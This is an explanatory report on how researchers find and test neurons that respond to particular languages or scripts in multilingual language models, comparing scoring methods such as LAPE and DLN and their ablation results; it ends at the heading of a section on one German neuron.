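# Language-specific and script-specific neurons in multilingual language models

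## How a language model processes text in many languages

A language-specific neuron is a unit inside a multilingual language model that responds more to text in one or a few languages than to text in others. A script-specific neuron responds to a writing system, such as Cyrillic or Devanagari, regardless of the language. Both kinds arise in training rather than by design, and changing the activity of a small share of them can change the language in which the model writes. Researchers disagree about what these neurons detect, and the disagreement depends on how a model takes in and processes text.

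### From a sentence to a prediction

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current large language models. Such a model takes a stretch of text and assigns every item in a fixed list a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program picks one item, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

*One Form to Transfer Them All* (Zhang, Jencks and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hindi sentence किताब बहुत अच्छी है (*kitaab bahut achchhii hai*, "the book is very good") as an example. Before a model processes this sentence, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or fragments of characters. Every token has a number in the tokenizer's vocabulary, and the model receives only these numbers. It uses each number to look up one row of a large table. That row is the token's embedding,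 a vector of hundreds or thousands of values. The table can make up much of a model's parameters. *Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling* (Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček, 2023) reports that it holds 192 million of the 270 million parameters in the base version of XLM-R, an older multilingual model.

From here on, each position in the sentence has its own running vector, the residual stream. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads the stream, does a computation and adds the result back. Attention blocks move information between positions. The adjective अच्छी has a feminine ending because किताब is a feminine noun, so to predict that ending after बहुत ("very"), the model needs information from the first word, and only attention can carry it forward. Feed-forward blocks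 work on each position separately. They hold about two thirds of all parameters, according to Gurnee and colleagues, and they contain the neurons this report covers.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into probabilities. A multilingual vocabulary contains Hindi, Russian and English tokens, and no part of the architecture sets the output language. The model continues a Hindi text in Hindi when it gives Hindi tokens high scores, and it has to learn during training how to raise those scores.

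Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a given text. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) switch neurons off and measure how much perplexity rises on a million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language. They used only text from after September 2022, so that neither of their main models, LLaMA-2 and BLOOM, could have seen it in training. Perplexity is based on an average over tokens, so it is risky to compare its level in Hindi with its level in English, because a tokenizer that cuts words into many small pieces makes some of those pieces very easy to predict. It is safer to compare perplexity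 on the same text, with the same tokenizer, before and after switching neurons off.

### What a neuron is

Let $\tilde{h}$ be the vector, of width $d$, that reaches the feed-forward block at one position. In a plain block, as Tang and colleagues write it, the output is

$$h = \mathrm{act}(\tilde{h} W_1)\, W_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ has $d$ rows and $4d$ columns, and each column belongs to one neuron. Neuron $j$ multiplies the incoming vector by its column and adds up the products, which gives a large positive sum if the vector resembles the column. The function act then leaves large positive sums nearly as they are and squashes negative ones to about zero. The result, $a_j$, is the neuron's activation for that token. Row $j$ of $W_2$ holds the vector that the neuron writes, and the block's output is the sum of all these rows, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. So a neuron has an input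 side, the pattern to which it responds, and an output side, what it adds to the residual stream when it does. (The fuller formula in Gurnee and colleagues also has bias terms, a normalization of the input and the addition back into the stream.)

Most recent models, LLaMA among them, use a gated block:

$$h = \left(\mathrm{act}(\tilde{h} W_1) \otimes \tilde{h} W_3\right) W_2$$

Here ⊗ means multiplication entry by entry. Each neuron now computes two numbers from the same input, a gate value from $W_1$ and a second factor from $W_3$, and their product scales the vector it writes. Tang and colleagues take the gate value as the activation and count the neuron as active on a token if that value is above zero. This convention ignores the second factor. With a gate value of 2, for example, the neuron counts as active, but it writes its vector with the sign reversed if the second factor is −0.5,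 and writes almost nothing if the second factor is near zero. Setting the gate value to zero still silences the neuron completely, whatever the second factor is.

Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 of these units in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, 2.29 million in the 70-billion-parameter version, and 492,000 in a 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM model.

Many neurons activate for several unrelated properties of the input. Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons polysemantic, and call a neuron monosemantic if it activates for exactly one property. They attribute polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which a network with more properties to represent than neurons spreads each property over a combination of neurons and uses each neuron in many combinations. In the early layers of the models they studied, single neurons fired on large collections of unrelated short phrases, and the model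 could identify a compound such as "social security" only from several neurons together. Properties of the wider context, such as whether a text is Python code, more often seemed to have a dedicated neuron, mostly in the middle layers, though Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that these neurons are strictly monosemantic. A neuron that fires on Hindi may therefore also fire on properties unrelated to Hindi, and switching it off removes its contribution to those as well.

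### How tokenizers split different scripts

Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary from frequency. Byte-pair encoding, as Limisiewicz and colleagues describe it, starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in the training text into a new unit, until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. The other common method, unigram, starts with a very large set of candidate strings and removes those that contribute least to the probability of the training text. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (2023) gives vocabulary sizes of about 32,000 entries for LLaMA and about 250,000 for highly multilingual models such as BLOOM and XLM-R.

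Many current tokenizers start from bytes rather than characters, and some scripts use more bytes per character than others. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, a plain Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and a Devanagari or common Chinese character three. The Hindi word किताब has five characters, counting vowel signs, and so takes 15 bytes, while *kitaab* in Latin letters takes six. The tokenizer needs more merges to build the Devanagari spelling into a single token, and it makes them only if the pieces are frequent enough. Zhang and colleagues trained one byte-level tokenizer on eight languages and ran it on parallel text. Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam took roughly three times as many tokens as the same text in Latin letters. Russian showed no such increase, although its letters take two bytes each, so byte length can't be the whole explanation.

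Chinese differs because one character often represents a whole syllable or word. In a six-language tokenizer that Limisiewicz and colleagues trained with byte-pair encoding, Chinese tokens averaged 2.03 characters, compared with 3.7 for Arabic, 3.97 for Greek and 4.22 for English. Chinese text also used a wider range of the vocabulary, with an average token frequency rank of 4,294, compared with 2,143 for English.

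A token is a fixed string, so a token made of Devanagari letters cannot occur in purely Latin text. Even the Cyrillic а and the Latin a, which look alike on the page, are different characters to a tokenizer. What remains to share across scripts is digits, punctuation and stray foreign words. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between two languages with a weighted form of Jaccard similarity,

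$$J_w = \frac{\sum_t \min(c_1(t), c_2(t))}{\sum_t \max(c_1(t), c_2(t))}$$

where $c_1(t)$ and $c_2(t)$ are the counts of token $t$ in equally large samples of the two languages. They first removed punctuation and lines that mixed languages. English and Spanish overlapped substantially. Russian–Polish, Hindi–Urdu and Tamil–Malayalam, all related pairs in different scripts, came out at or near zero.

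Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, report much higher counts: English and Chinese web text share 68% of the distinct tokens that occur in either, and English and Spanish share 88%. These counts are compatible with the earlier result because they are unweighted, so a Chinese token that appears once in millions of English sentences counts as much as a comma. Weighted by use, "almost no shared tokens" is a fair description. Kallini and colleagues also note that the shared tokens with matching meanings in Chinese and Arabic are often English words mixed into the other text. *Subword Mapping and Anchoring across Languages* (2021) reports the same of joint tokenizers for pairs of languages in different scripts.

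Languages that share an alphabet can share tokens even when their words are spelled differently. *Improving Statistical Machine Translation for a Resource-Poor Language Using Related Resource-Rich Languages* (2014) compares a sentence from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in Spanish and Portuguese and finds that only about 17% of the words are identical, although the languages have about 90% of their vocabulary in common. Most of the difference is in spelling, as in *nacen* and *nascem* or *dignidad* and *dignidade*. A tokenizer can split words into smaller pieces, so it can reuse *dignidad* in both languages and add a short ending in Portuguese. The token overlap should therefore be well above 17%, and probably above that of English and Spanish, which are less closely related.

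A token shared by two languages enters the model with the same embedding in both. Limisiewicz and colleagues give the example of *a*, which is an article in English and a preposition in Spanish. The model can distinguish the two only by using attention to draw on the surrounding tokens. But a Devanagari token narrows the language down to a handful before any attention is applied.

### Why Hindi and Devanagari are hard to tell apart

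Suppose that a neuron fires on 80% of the tokens in a Hindi corpus and on almost none in English, French or Chinese. It is tempting to call it a Hindi neuron. But nearly every token in an ordinary Hindi corpus is in Devanagari, and if no other language in the comparison uses that script, a neuron that responds to Devanagari letters will produce exactly the same numbers. So will a neuron that responds to a few dozen very frequent Hindi tokens, such as है ("is") and its neighbours. Only unusual text separates the three:

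| Text | A neuron for Hindi | A neuron for Devanagari | A neuron for frequent Hindi tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Devanagari | fires | fires | fires |
| Marathi, also in Devanagari | silent | fires | fires where tokens coincide |
| Hindi in Latin letters | fires | silent | silent |

A model may not recognize romanized Hindi as Hindi, which weakens the romanization test in the last row, even though it looks like the cleanest one. Zhang and colleagues' largest model, pretrained on ordinary text and then fine-tuned to classify short Hindi commands, reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure out of 100) of 84.7. The same pretrained model, fine-tuned and tested on romanized commands, reached 57.1. A model trained on romanized text from the start of pretraining scored 86.3, so the Latin letters had not destroyed the information. If a neuron does not activate on romanized Hindi, it may be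 tied to the script, or the model may have had too little training on romanized text to recognize the language.

Spoken Hindi and Urdu are nearly identical, but their scripts are unrelated. Hämmerl, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Literal Token Overlap*, point out that transfer between them works well (a model trained on a task in one can do it in the other) even though the two share few literal tokens. This suggests that models can represent something the languages have in common apart from their scripts. However, transfer failed when Zhang and colleagues trained small models on Hindi and Urdu alone, each in its own script. The F1 score on a three-way inference task was 0.34 (on a scale to 1), about what guessing would give. Converting both languages to phonetic symbols raised it to 0.64.

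When two languages share a script, differences in letters mostly can't explain why a neuron responds to only one of them, but differences in tokens still can. A neuron that fires on Portuguese and not on Spanish can't be responding to the Latin alphabet, but it could be responding to tokens such as *não* and *ção*. Gurnee and colleagues add that averaging a neuron's activation over whole passages cannot distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns or French verbs.

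### The question and three answers to it

Work on single neurons is older than today's large decoder models. Before 2023, researchers had looked for neurons tied to particular languages in multilingual translation systems. They had also studied how encoders such as mBERT and XLM-R, which turn text into vectors but do not generate it, align meanings across languages. In decoder models, the search began with neurons for French and German, and Tang and colleagues then used an entropy score, LAPE, to extend it to whole sets of neurons.

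Tang and colleagues, and Kojima and colleagues in the same year, argue that neurons that fire mostly on one language control which language the model uses. In its strong form, this is a claim about language routing, an internal signal of the current language that later computation relies on and that does not depend on particular words or letters.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* that the neurons respond mainly to the surface of the text, meaning its script and frequent tokens. The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because this one concerns what activates a neuron and the other concerns how the neuron affects the output. A neuron could respond only to Devanagari letters and still make the next token more likely to be Hindi.

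A third group holds that single neurons are the wrong unit to study because so many are polysemantic. Deng and colleagues (2025) and Andrylie and colleagues (2025) look for language-specific sparse features instead. These features are directions in a model's activations. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns a large set of them by reconstructing each activation as a sum of only a few.

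## How neurons that respond to one language are found

A model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many to inspect one at a time. Researchers instead run the model on text in several languages, record every neuron's activations, score each neuron and keep those at one end of the ranking. The published methods differ mainly in the score. Some use activations alone, which measures what a neuron responds to, while others measure how much the model's output changes without the neuron.

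### Ranking neurons as language classifiers

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, treat each neuron as a crude detector for one language and ask how good a detector it is. They adapted a procedure that Suau Cuadros and colleagues had built for word-level concepts, such as the senses of a homograph. They used 500 texts in each of six languages (English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese), half from a paraphrase dataset and half from a translation dataset. To find French neurons, they labelled the 500 French texts 1 and the other 2,500 texts 0. For neuron $m$ and a text $i$ of $T$ tokens, they then averaged the neuron's output over the text:

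$$z_{m,i} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{m,i,t}$$

The original procedure used each neuron's maximum response to a text instead of its average. Because a single word can produce a high maximum, the average is better for finding neurons that respond steadily throughout the text, which is closer to what a language detector should do.

Next, they sorted the 3,000 texts by this average and measured how far the French texts gather at the top. Their measure is average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. In practice it amounts to

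$$AP_m = \frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{i\,:\,b_i=1} \frac{\text{French texts ranked at or above } i}{\text{all texts ranked at or above } i}$$

where $b_i$ is the label and $N^+$ the number of French texts. With only two French texts, ranked first and third, the result would be (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. A neuron that ranks all 500 French texts above everything else scores 1. One whose output has nothing to do with French scores about 0.17, the share of French in the collection, and one that ranks every French text last scores about 0.09.

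Kojima and colleagues keep the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest. The lowest are useful too because a neuron whose output is reliably lower on French than on anything else identifies French just as well as one whose output is higher.

They use "neuron" more broadly than this report has so far. They count 1,359,872 units in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, almost four times the 352,000 that Tang and colleagues count in the same model. The larger number equals the total number of outputs from the linear maps in all 32 layers, including those in attention (each layer has five maps with 4,096 outputs and two with 11,008). Some of the 2,000 units per language are therefore probably in attention blocks.

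### Activation probability and its entropy

Language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, compares all the languages at once. Tang and colleagues ran 100 million Wikipedia tokens per language through each model, in English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. (They left out Japanese for BLOOM, which had not trained on it.) They kept only the sign of each activation. For neuron $j$ and language $k$, this leaves the activation probability

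$$p_j^k = \Pr\left(a_j > 0 \mid \text{language } k\right),$$

the share of tokens in that language on which the neuron's activation is above zero. Dividing by the sum over all $l$ languages gives values $\tilde{p}_j^k$ that add up to 1, and the score is the entropy of these values:

$$\mathrm{LAPE}_j = -\sum_{k=1}^{l} \tilde{p}_j^k \log \tilde{p}_j^k$$

The entropy is zero if the neuron fires in one language only. It reaches its maximum, $\ln l$, if the neuron fires equally often in all of them, so a low score means a specific neuron. Here are four made-up neurons and four languages, for which the maximum is 1.39 nats (units of entropy with natural logarithms):

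| Neuron | Language A | B | C | D | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires mostly on A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Fires on everything, most on A | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.35 |
| Almost never fires | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.71 |
| Fires on everything except A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.10 |

The first row already sums to 1, so its four entropy terms are 0.18, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.15. The second row sums to 2.60, and dividing by that sum turns 0.95 into 0.37 and each 0.55 into 0.21, which is nearly an even spread. The second neuron fires on A more reliably than the first, but its firing is weak evidence of which language the text is in.

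The third row is the first row divided by 100. Normalization removes this difference, so a neuron that fires on eight tokens in a thousand gets the same score as one that fires on eight in ten. When activity is that rare, a few odd pages in a corpus could produce the pattern, so Tang and colleagues add a threshold. Of the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE, they keep those whose activation probability in at least one language is above the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which is 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. A neuron counts as specific to every language in which it exceeds this threshold, so it can be specific to two or three.

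The threshold also excludes some very specific neurons. In LLaMA-2 70B it is 0.515, so a selected neuron has to fire on more than half of the tokens in at least one language. A neuron that fired on 40% of Hindi tokens and on nothing else would be excluded, even though its LAPE would be zero, the best possible score. A neuron that responds to a script or a language could fire often enough to be selected, but a few dozen frequent words probably don't make up half of a language's tokens. In this model, LAPE is therefore unlikely to select a neuron that responds to only a few frequent tokens, though it could well select one that responds to many.

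### Variants of the score

Tang and colleagues compared the entropy over activation probabilities with simpler methods. One of them, based on work by Voita and colleagues, calls a neuron language-specific if its activation probability in that language exceeds 95%. This method doesn't compare languages, so a neuron that fires on nearly every token of every language counts as specific to all of them. Another method replaces the activation probability with the neuron's mean activation in each language, then normalizes and computes the entropy as before. The mean gives weight to strong responses, but a few extreme tokens can dominate it. It can also be negative, and entropy is undefined for negative shares, so the method needs an extra convention to handle them. For a further comparison, Tang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on instructions in each language and picked the parameters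 that changed little for one or two languages but a lot for the others.

They then switched off the 1% of neurons that each method selected in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. With LAPE, perplexity rose mainly in the language whose neurons they had switched off. With mean activations, it also rose in other languages. For example, switching off Indonesian neurons raised perplexity on Spanish text. The other two methods showed no clear language-specific pattern.

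A later score merges the entropy and the threshold into one number. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) credits it to Shimao Zhang and colleagues, who are not the Zhang and colleagues of the romanization experiments:

$$\mathrm{score}_j = \mathrm{LAPE}_j - \lambda \max_k p_j^k$$

The second term lowers the score of a neuron that fires often in at least one language. With $\lambda$ = 0.341, the value for Llama 3.1 8B, the score of the first neuron in the table above drops from 0.71 to 0.44, and the score of the neuron that almost never fires stays at 0.71, so the ranking separates the two without a hard cutoff.

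Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, object to LAPE on two counts. Its scores depend on which languages are in the comparison, and its cutoff at zero discards whatever negative activations may convey. Their alternative, which they call Activation Probability 90p, scores each neuron within one language only:

$$r_j^k = \Pr\left(a_j^k > P_{90}(a_j^k)\right)$$

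They define $P_{90}$ as the 90th percentile of neuron $j$'s own activations in language $k$. Read literally, the formula can't rank neurons, because every neuron exceeds its own 90th percentile on about 10% of tokens and so scores about 0.10 in every language.

Mondal and colleagues' wording suggests instead that the percentile comes from the overall distribution of activations. That score varies between neurons, but it doesn't meet the objection about negative activations. In their statistics, the 90th percentile in Llama 3.1 is between 0.14 and 0.17, depending on the language, and a cutoff above zero ignores all negative activations and some weak positive ones. The score also shares a weakness with the 95% rule, since a neuron that is strongly active in all languages scores high in each of them. Computing each neuron's percentile over several languages pooled together is an alternative,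 but the scores would again depend on which languages are chosen.

(The activations in these statistics are not quite those of the other methods either. The 5th percentile for English is −0.79, but SiLU, the activation function in Llama 3.1, never goes below about −0.28. Mondal and colleagues seem to have recorded the value that enters the function rather than the one that leaves it. For LAPE this makes no difference, since the sign is the same on both sides.)

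### Comparing whole distributions

The September 2026 method keeps the full range of activations and compares languages pair by pair. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* calls it DLN. It starts from the same seven languages as Tang and colleagues, with 100,000 Wikipedia tokens in each. For every neuron and language, DLN builds a histogram of the activations, which approximates a density over activation values $v$. If the neuron has density $f$ in one language and $g$ in another, the overlap between the two languages is the area that lies under both curves:

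$$\mathrm{overlap}(f, g) = \int \min\{f(v), g(v)\}\, dv$$

An overlap of 1 means the neuron behaves identically in both languages, and 0 means one activation value is enough to tell the languages apart. Suppose the histogram has three bins, for low, middle and high activations. If the proportions of the neuron's activations in these bins are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for French and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for English, the overlap is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4.

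Next, DLN divides the languages into two groups. Seven languages can be split in 63 ways. For each split, the method finds the largest overlap between any two languages in opposite groups, and it chooses the split where this overlap is smallest. It selects the neuron if that overlap is below a cutoff $\tau$, set at the lowest 1% of values. In Llama 3.1 8B, $\tau$ is 0.40, so the three-bin neuron would be right at the cutoff. DLN labels each selected neuron with the languages in the smaller group. A neuron that separates Vietnamese from the other six languages is a Vietnamese neuron, and one that separates Chinese and Japanese from the other five belongs to both.

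DLN selected 3,626 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, 2,972 for a single language and 654 for two or three. To test them, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation on text in its own language with its average activation over the other languages, then measured the rise in the mean negative log-probability per token (the logarithm of perplexity). On held-out Wikipedia text, averaged over seven languages, the rise per neuron in the target language was 4.9 times as large for DLN neurons as for LAPE neurons, and 3.1 times as large as for neurons chosen with Shimao Zhang's score. The measure barely changed in other languages. Accuracy also fell on two multilingual tests. On one of them, the reading comprehension test Belebele, accuracy in the target language fell by 4.9 points with DLN neurons, 2.8 with LAPE neurons and 1.2 with Shimao Zhang's.

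Part of this advantage comes from how the neurons were deactivated. Tang and colleagues designed LAPE around whether a neuron's activation is above zero, and they deactivated neurons by setting them to zero. When the DLN researchers did the same in Llama 3.1 8B, the average damage over the seven languages was 0.37 for DLN and 0.41 for LAPE. DLN had selected about a third fewer neurons, so it still did more damage per neuron, but its advantage shrank to a factor of less than 1.5. Replacing an activation with a distant value does not seem to be damaging in every neuron, since random neurons moved by the same number of standard deviations did about 1% as much damage.

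The clearest evidence for considering negative activations comes from English. LAPE selected 61 English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and replacing their activations had no measurable effect on English. DLN selected 188, and replacing their activations raised the negative log-probability of English text by 1.47, which multiplies perplexity by about 4.3. Setting those 188 to zero had almost no effect. The neurons' original activations explain both DLN results. On English text, 70% of the neurons had a negative mean, and the mean over the whole set was about 0.05, compared with 0.69 on the other languages. Most of them are therefore better described as neurons for text that isn't English, and setting them to zero on English text changes their activations little. They correspond to the last row of the table above, a pattern that LAPE scores as unspecific.

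These neurons also affect which language the model writes in. In an experiment on turning English into another language, the researchers set one group of English neurons to its average on non-English text and the new language's neurons to their own average. The output was in the intended language 75% of the time with the 120 English neurons whose mean on English is negative, 15% with the 68 whose mean is positive, and 1% with LAPE's neurons. When the target was English, LAPE's neurons and the positive group did better than the negative group. Kojima and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about negative activations in 2024 by keeping the bottom of their ranking. Mondal and colleagues did not keep it, and neither did most later work built on LAPE.

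DLN also works on the product of the two factors in a gated block, but LAPE does much worse there because it relies on the product's sign. In every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the product is positive on almost exactly half of all tokens, whatever the language, so activation probabilities hardly differ between languages. Selecting neurons by the product instead of the gate value reduced the ratio of damage in the target language to damage in other languages from 22.8 to 4.5 for LAPE, and from 274 to 194 for DLN.

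DLN selected nearly the same neurons when its measure of how far two distributions differ was replaced with other bounded measures (Jaccard similarity of 0.92 to 0.99), and when the number of histogram bins varied from 50 to 800. Measures that depend on the size of the activations, such as Wasserstein distance, selected neurons that overlapped much less with the original set (0.47 to 0.58) and had less specific effects. The main results also held in a 70-billion-parameter Llama and in Aya 23, a model trained specifically for multilingual use. However, all these results come from the same seven languages and from models with gated blocks.

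### Cutoffs and comparison languages

Each of these methods keeps a fixed share or number of neurons, so it will always return some, even from a model with random weights. If someone divided an English corpus into seven parts at random and gave each part the name of a language, LAPE would still select 1% of the neurons. Their scores would all be close to the maximum of 1.95, which would reveal the problem, but the number of neurons selected would be the same as with real languages. A count of 23,000 language-specific neurons in LLaMA-2 70B therefore mostly reflects the model's total of 2.29 million neurons. Evidence that the selected neurons are special has to come from something other than the count, such as their scores or the effect of changing them.

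There is also no natural cutoff for selecting these neurons, because language specificity seems to be a matter of degree. When Tang and colleagues deactivated French neurons, varying the selected share from 0 to 10%, perplexity rose considerably on French but changed little on most other languages, with Spanish the exception. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the ratio of damage in the target language to damage in other languages fell from 146 to 69 as the share of DLN neurons selected rose from 1.5% to 5%.

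The choice of comparison languages affects the result more directly. A neuron might fire on 80% of Hindi tokens and 5% of English and French ones. In a comparison of these three languages, its LAPE is 0.43, well below the maximum of 1.10. If the neuron responds to Devanagari, it will also fire on 80% of Marathi tokens, and adding Marathi to the comparison raises its score to 0.92, against a maximum of 1.39. The same neuron now looks shared by two languages rather than specific to Hindi, and its score may no longer be in the lowest 1%. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the score is relative to the languages compared, and that there is no absolute threshold for a single language. Mondal and colleagues ran LAPE on two sets of languages, the original seven and a second set of English plus nine Indian languages, though they chose the second to study how models represent Indian languages in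 their various scripts.

Five of the seven languages in the original set use the Latin alphabet. A neuron that responds to Latin letters fires on all five, so its LAPE is at least 1.61 out of a maximum of 1.95, and a score that high makes it unlikely to be selected. A neuron that responds to Chinese characters fires on at most two of the languages, so its LAPE can be 0.69 or lower. LAPE can therefore find neurons for scripts that few of the compared languages use and miss neurons for the script that most of them use, even if the model contains equally many of both.

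DLN would find the Latin neuron but mislabel it. The best split separates the five Latin-script languages from Chinese and Japanese, and DLN names the neuron after the smaller group. It would therefore label a neuron that fires on Latin letters as a Chinese and Japanese neuron. The English neurons with negative means show that DLN does name neurons after languages on which they are mostly inactive.

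### Disagreements between the results

Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the neurons LAPE selected for Chinese and Japanese overlap, which they attributed to shared characters. Kojima and colleagues found an overlap of less than 5% for every pair of languages. These figures may not conflict, because they come from different models and from methods that treat shared neurons differently.

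Suppose a neuron fires equally often on Chinese and Japanese and never on anything else. Its LAPE is 0.69, lower than that of the first neuron in the table, so it easily counts as specific to both. Kojima and colleagues' method instead selects neurons that separate Chinese from everything else, including Japanese. This neuron ranks 500 Japanese texts alongside the 500 Chinese ones at the top, so its average precision for Chinese is only about 0.5. If a thousand other neurons score higher, it isn't selected for Chinese, and the same applies to Japanese. The low overlap between the neurons found for different languages is therefore partly a result of the method.

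The 5% figure also comes from a single small model, XGLM with 564 million parameters, in which Chinese and Japanese share 27 of their 2,000 neurons. Two random selections of that size would share about 18. The largest overlap, 93, is between French and Chinese, which language relatedness cannot explain. It probably arises because the method pools the top and bottom of each ranking, so a neuron with high output on French and low output on Chinese enters both lists. Kojima and colleagues note that Chinese and Japanese overlap more than other pairs in LLaMA-2 7B, though not in every model, so the two groups agree on the direction for LLaMA-2.

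DLN is designed to look for shared neurons, and it finds the most. Of the 403 neurons that it associates with Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B, 27 are associated with Chinese alone, 232 with Chinese and Japanese, and 78 with Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese, so at least 77% of the Chinese neurons are also Japanese. Replacing the activations of the 27 Chinese-only neurons hardly affected Chinese, while replacing those of the 232 neurons shared with Japanese raised the negative log-probability of Chinese by 1.24 and of Japanese by 0.92. This is evidence that the two languages really do share neurons, even if one doubts the labels DLN assigns, but it doesn't show whether the languages share characters, words or something more abstract.

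The methods also select different neurons. Mondal and colleagues call the sets from LAPE and from their 90th-percentile criterion "largely disjoint", based on how the neurons are distributed across layers. Part of the difference may come from the comparison languages, as LAPE used seven or ten and the percentile criterion used five. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* allows a cleaner comparison because it applies LAPE and DLN to the same model and languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons and DLN selected 2,972 for single languages, but only 989 were in both sets, a Jaccard similarity of 0.15.

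The 989 neurons that both methods selected had the most specific effects. Replacing their activations damaged the target language about 200 times as much as the others, compared with 75 times for neurons selected only by DLN and 5 times for those selected only by LAPE. Agreement between methods may therefore be a better filter than any one score. The test again used averages from other languages, which favors DLN, so the low figure for LAPE's remaining 3,598 neurons should be treated with some caution.

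LAPE identifies far fewer neurons for English than for other languages. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues count 836 for English and between 4,980 and 6,154 for each of the other six languages. The table lists these counts alongside those for BLOOM (summed over its layers) and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Language | LAPE, LLaMA-2 70B | LAPE, BLOOM 7.1B | LAPE, Llama 3.1 8B | DLN, Llama 3.1 8B: one language | DLN, Llama 3.1 8B: shared |
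|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 836 | 445 | 61 | 188 | 76 |
| Chinese | 5,153 | 653 | 715 | 27 | 376 |
| French | 6,082 | 680 | 822 | 780 | 198 |
| Spanish | 6,154 | 918 | 619 | 616 | 220 |
| Vietnamese | 4,980 | 551 | 442 | 199 | 148 |
| Indonesian | 6,106 | 2,823 | 1,057 | 915 | 84 |
| Japanese | 5,216 | not tested | 871 | 247 | 371 |

The columns are not strictly comparable. In the original LAPE, Tang and colleagues allow a neuron to count for several languages, so their LLaMA-2 70B column adds up to about 34,500 for 23,000 neurons, an average of 1.5 languages per neuron. The LAPE column for Llama 3.1 adds up to exactly the number of neurons selected, so the DLN researchers' version of LAPE must assign each neuron to a single language.

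Tang and colleagues speculate that English needs fewer language-specific neurons because it dominates the training data, making up 89.7% of LLaMA-2's text. In BLOOM, this pattern holds only for the languages with the most and least data. English has the largest share (33.7%) and the fewest language-specific neurons, while Indonesian has the smallest share (1.4%) and by far the most neurons. But Vietnamese, with 3% of the data, has fewer neurons than Chinese, French or Spanish, which each make up 12 to 18% of the data.

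Negative activations also explain part of the gap, since LAPE can't select a neuron that signals English with a negative activation. Under LAPE, the other six languages average about 12 times as many neurons as English in Llama 3.1 8B. Under DLN, counting only neurons specific to one language, they average about 2.5 times as many. The corpora may explain some of the remaining gap, because English names, titles and quotations appear in text in every language. A neuron that responds to English would then sometimes fire on text in all the languages, which would raise its LAPE.

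## One German neuron examined in detail

The methods above select hundreds or thousands of neurons but do not trace what happens in the model after one of them fires. The neuron that researchers have followed most closely responds to German and belongs to Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters and only 12,288 neurons. The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the Pile, a public and mostly English dataset, and released copies of each model from many points in training. Researchers can use these checkpoints to watch the neuron form.

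### Probes with a single neuron

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues restricted each probe to one neuron, so it could succeed only if that neuron alone separated the classes. They took about 28,000 passages of up to 512 tokens from European Parliament proceedings in nine languages, averaged each neuron's activation over each passage, and trained the probes to tell one language from the other eight. All the languages except Greek use the Latin alphabet, so a neuron that distinguishes French or German from the rest can't simply be detecting script.

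They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of passages labelled French that really are French) and recall $R$ (the share of French passages that the probe labels French):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

To make up for the averaging, Gurnee and colleagues also recorded the best neurons' activations token by token. The French neuron fired on French text and almost nowhere else, apart from French names and other words closely tied to France. They suggest that such neurons help the model disambiguate tokens like *die*, which is a verb in English and an article in German.

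Fixing a single neuron at zero in Pythia-70M raised the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by an average of 8% on French passages and hardly changed it on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, which has about 524,000 neurons, fixing one neuron at zero raised the loss by only 0.2%. The neurons the paper shows from the larger model respond to document sources, such as US patents, so the 0.2% may not come from a language neuron, and the difference between the two models is not clearly an effect of size.

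They also warn that the parliamentary passages are alike in style and topic, so a probe might detect these instead of language. A shared style can't by itself separate French from German, but a neuron that responded only to the set phrases of French parliamentary speech could still score highly.

### Neuron 669 in layer 3

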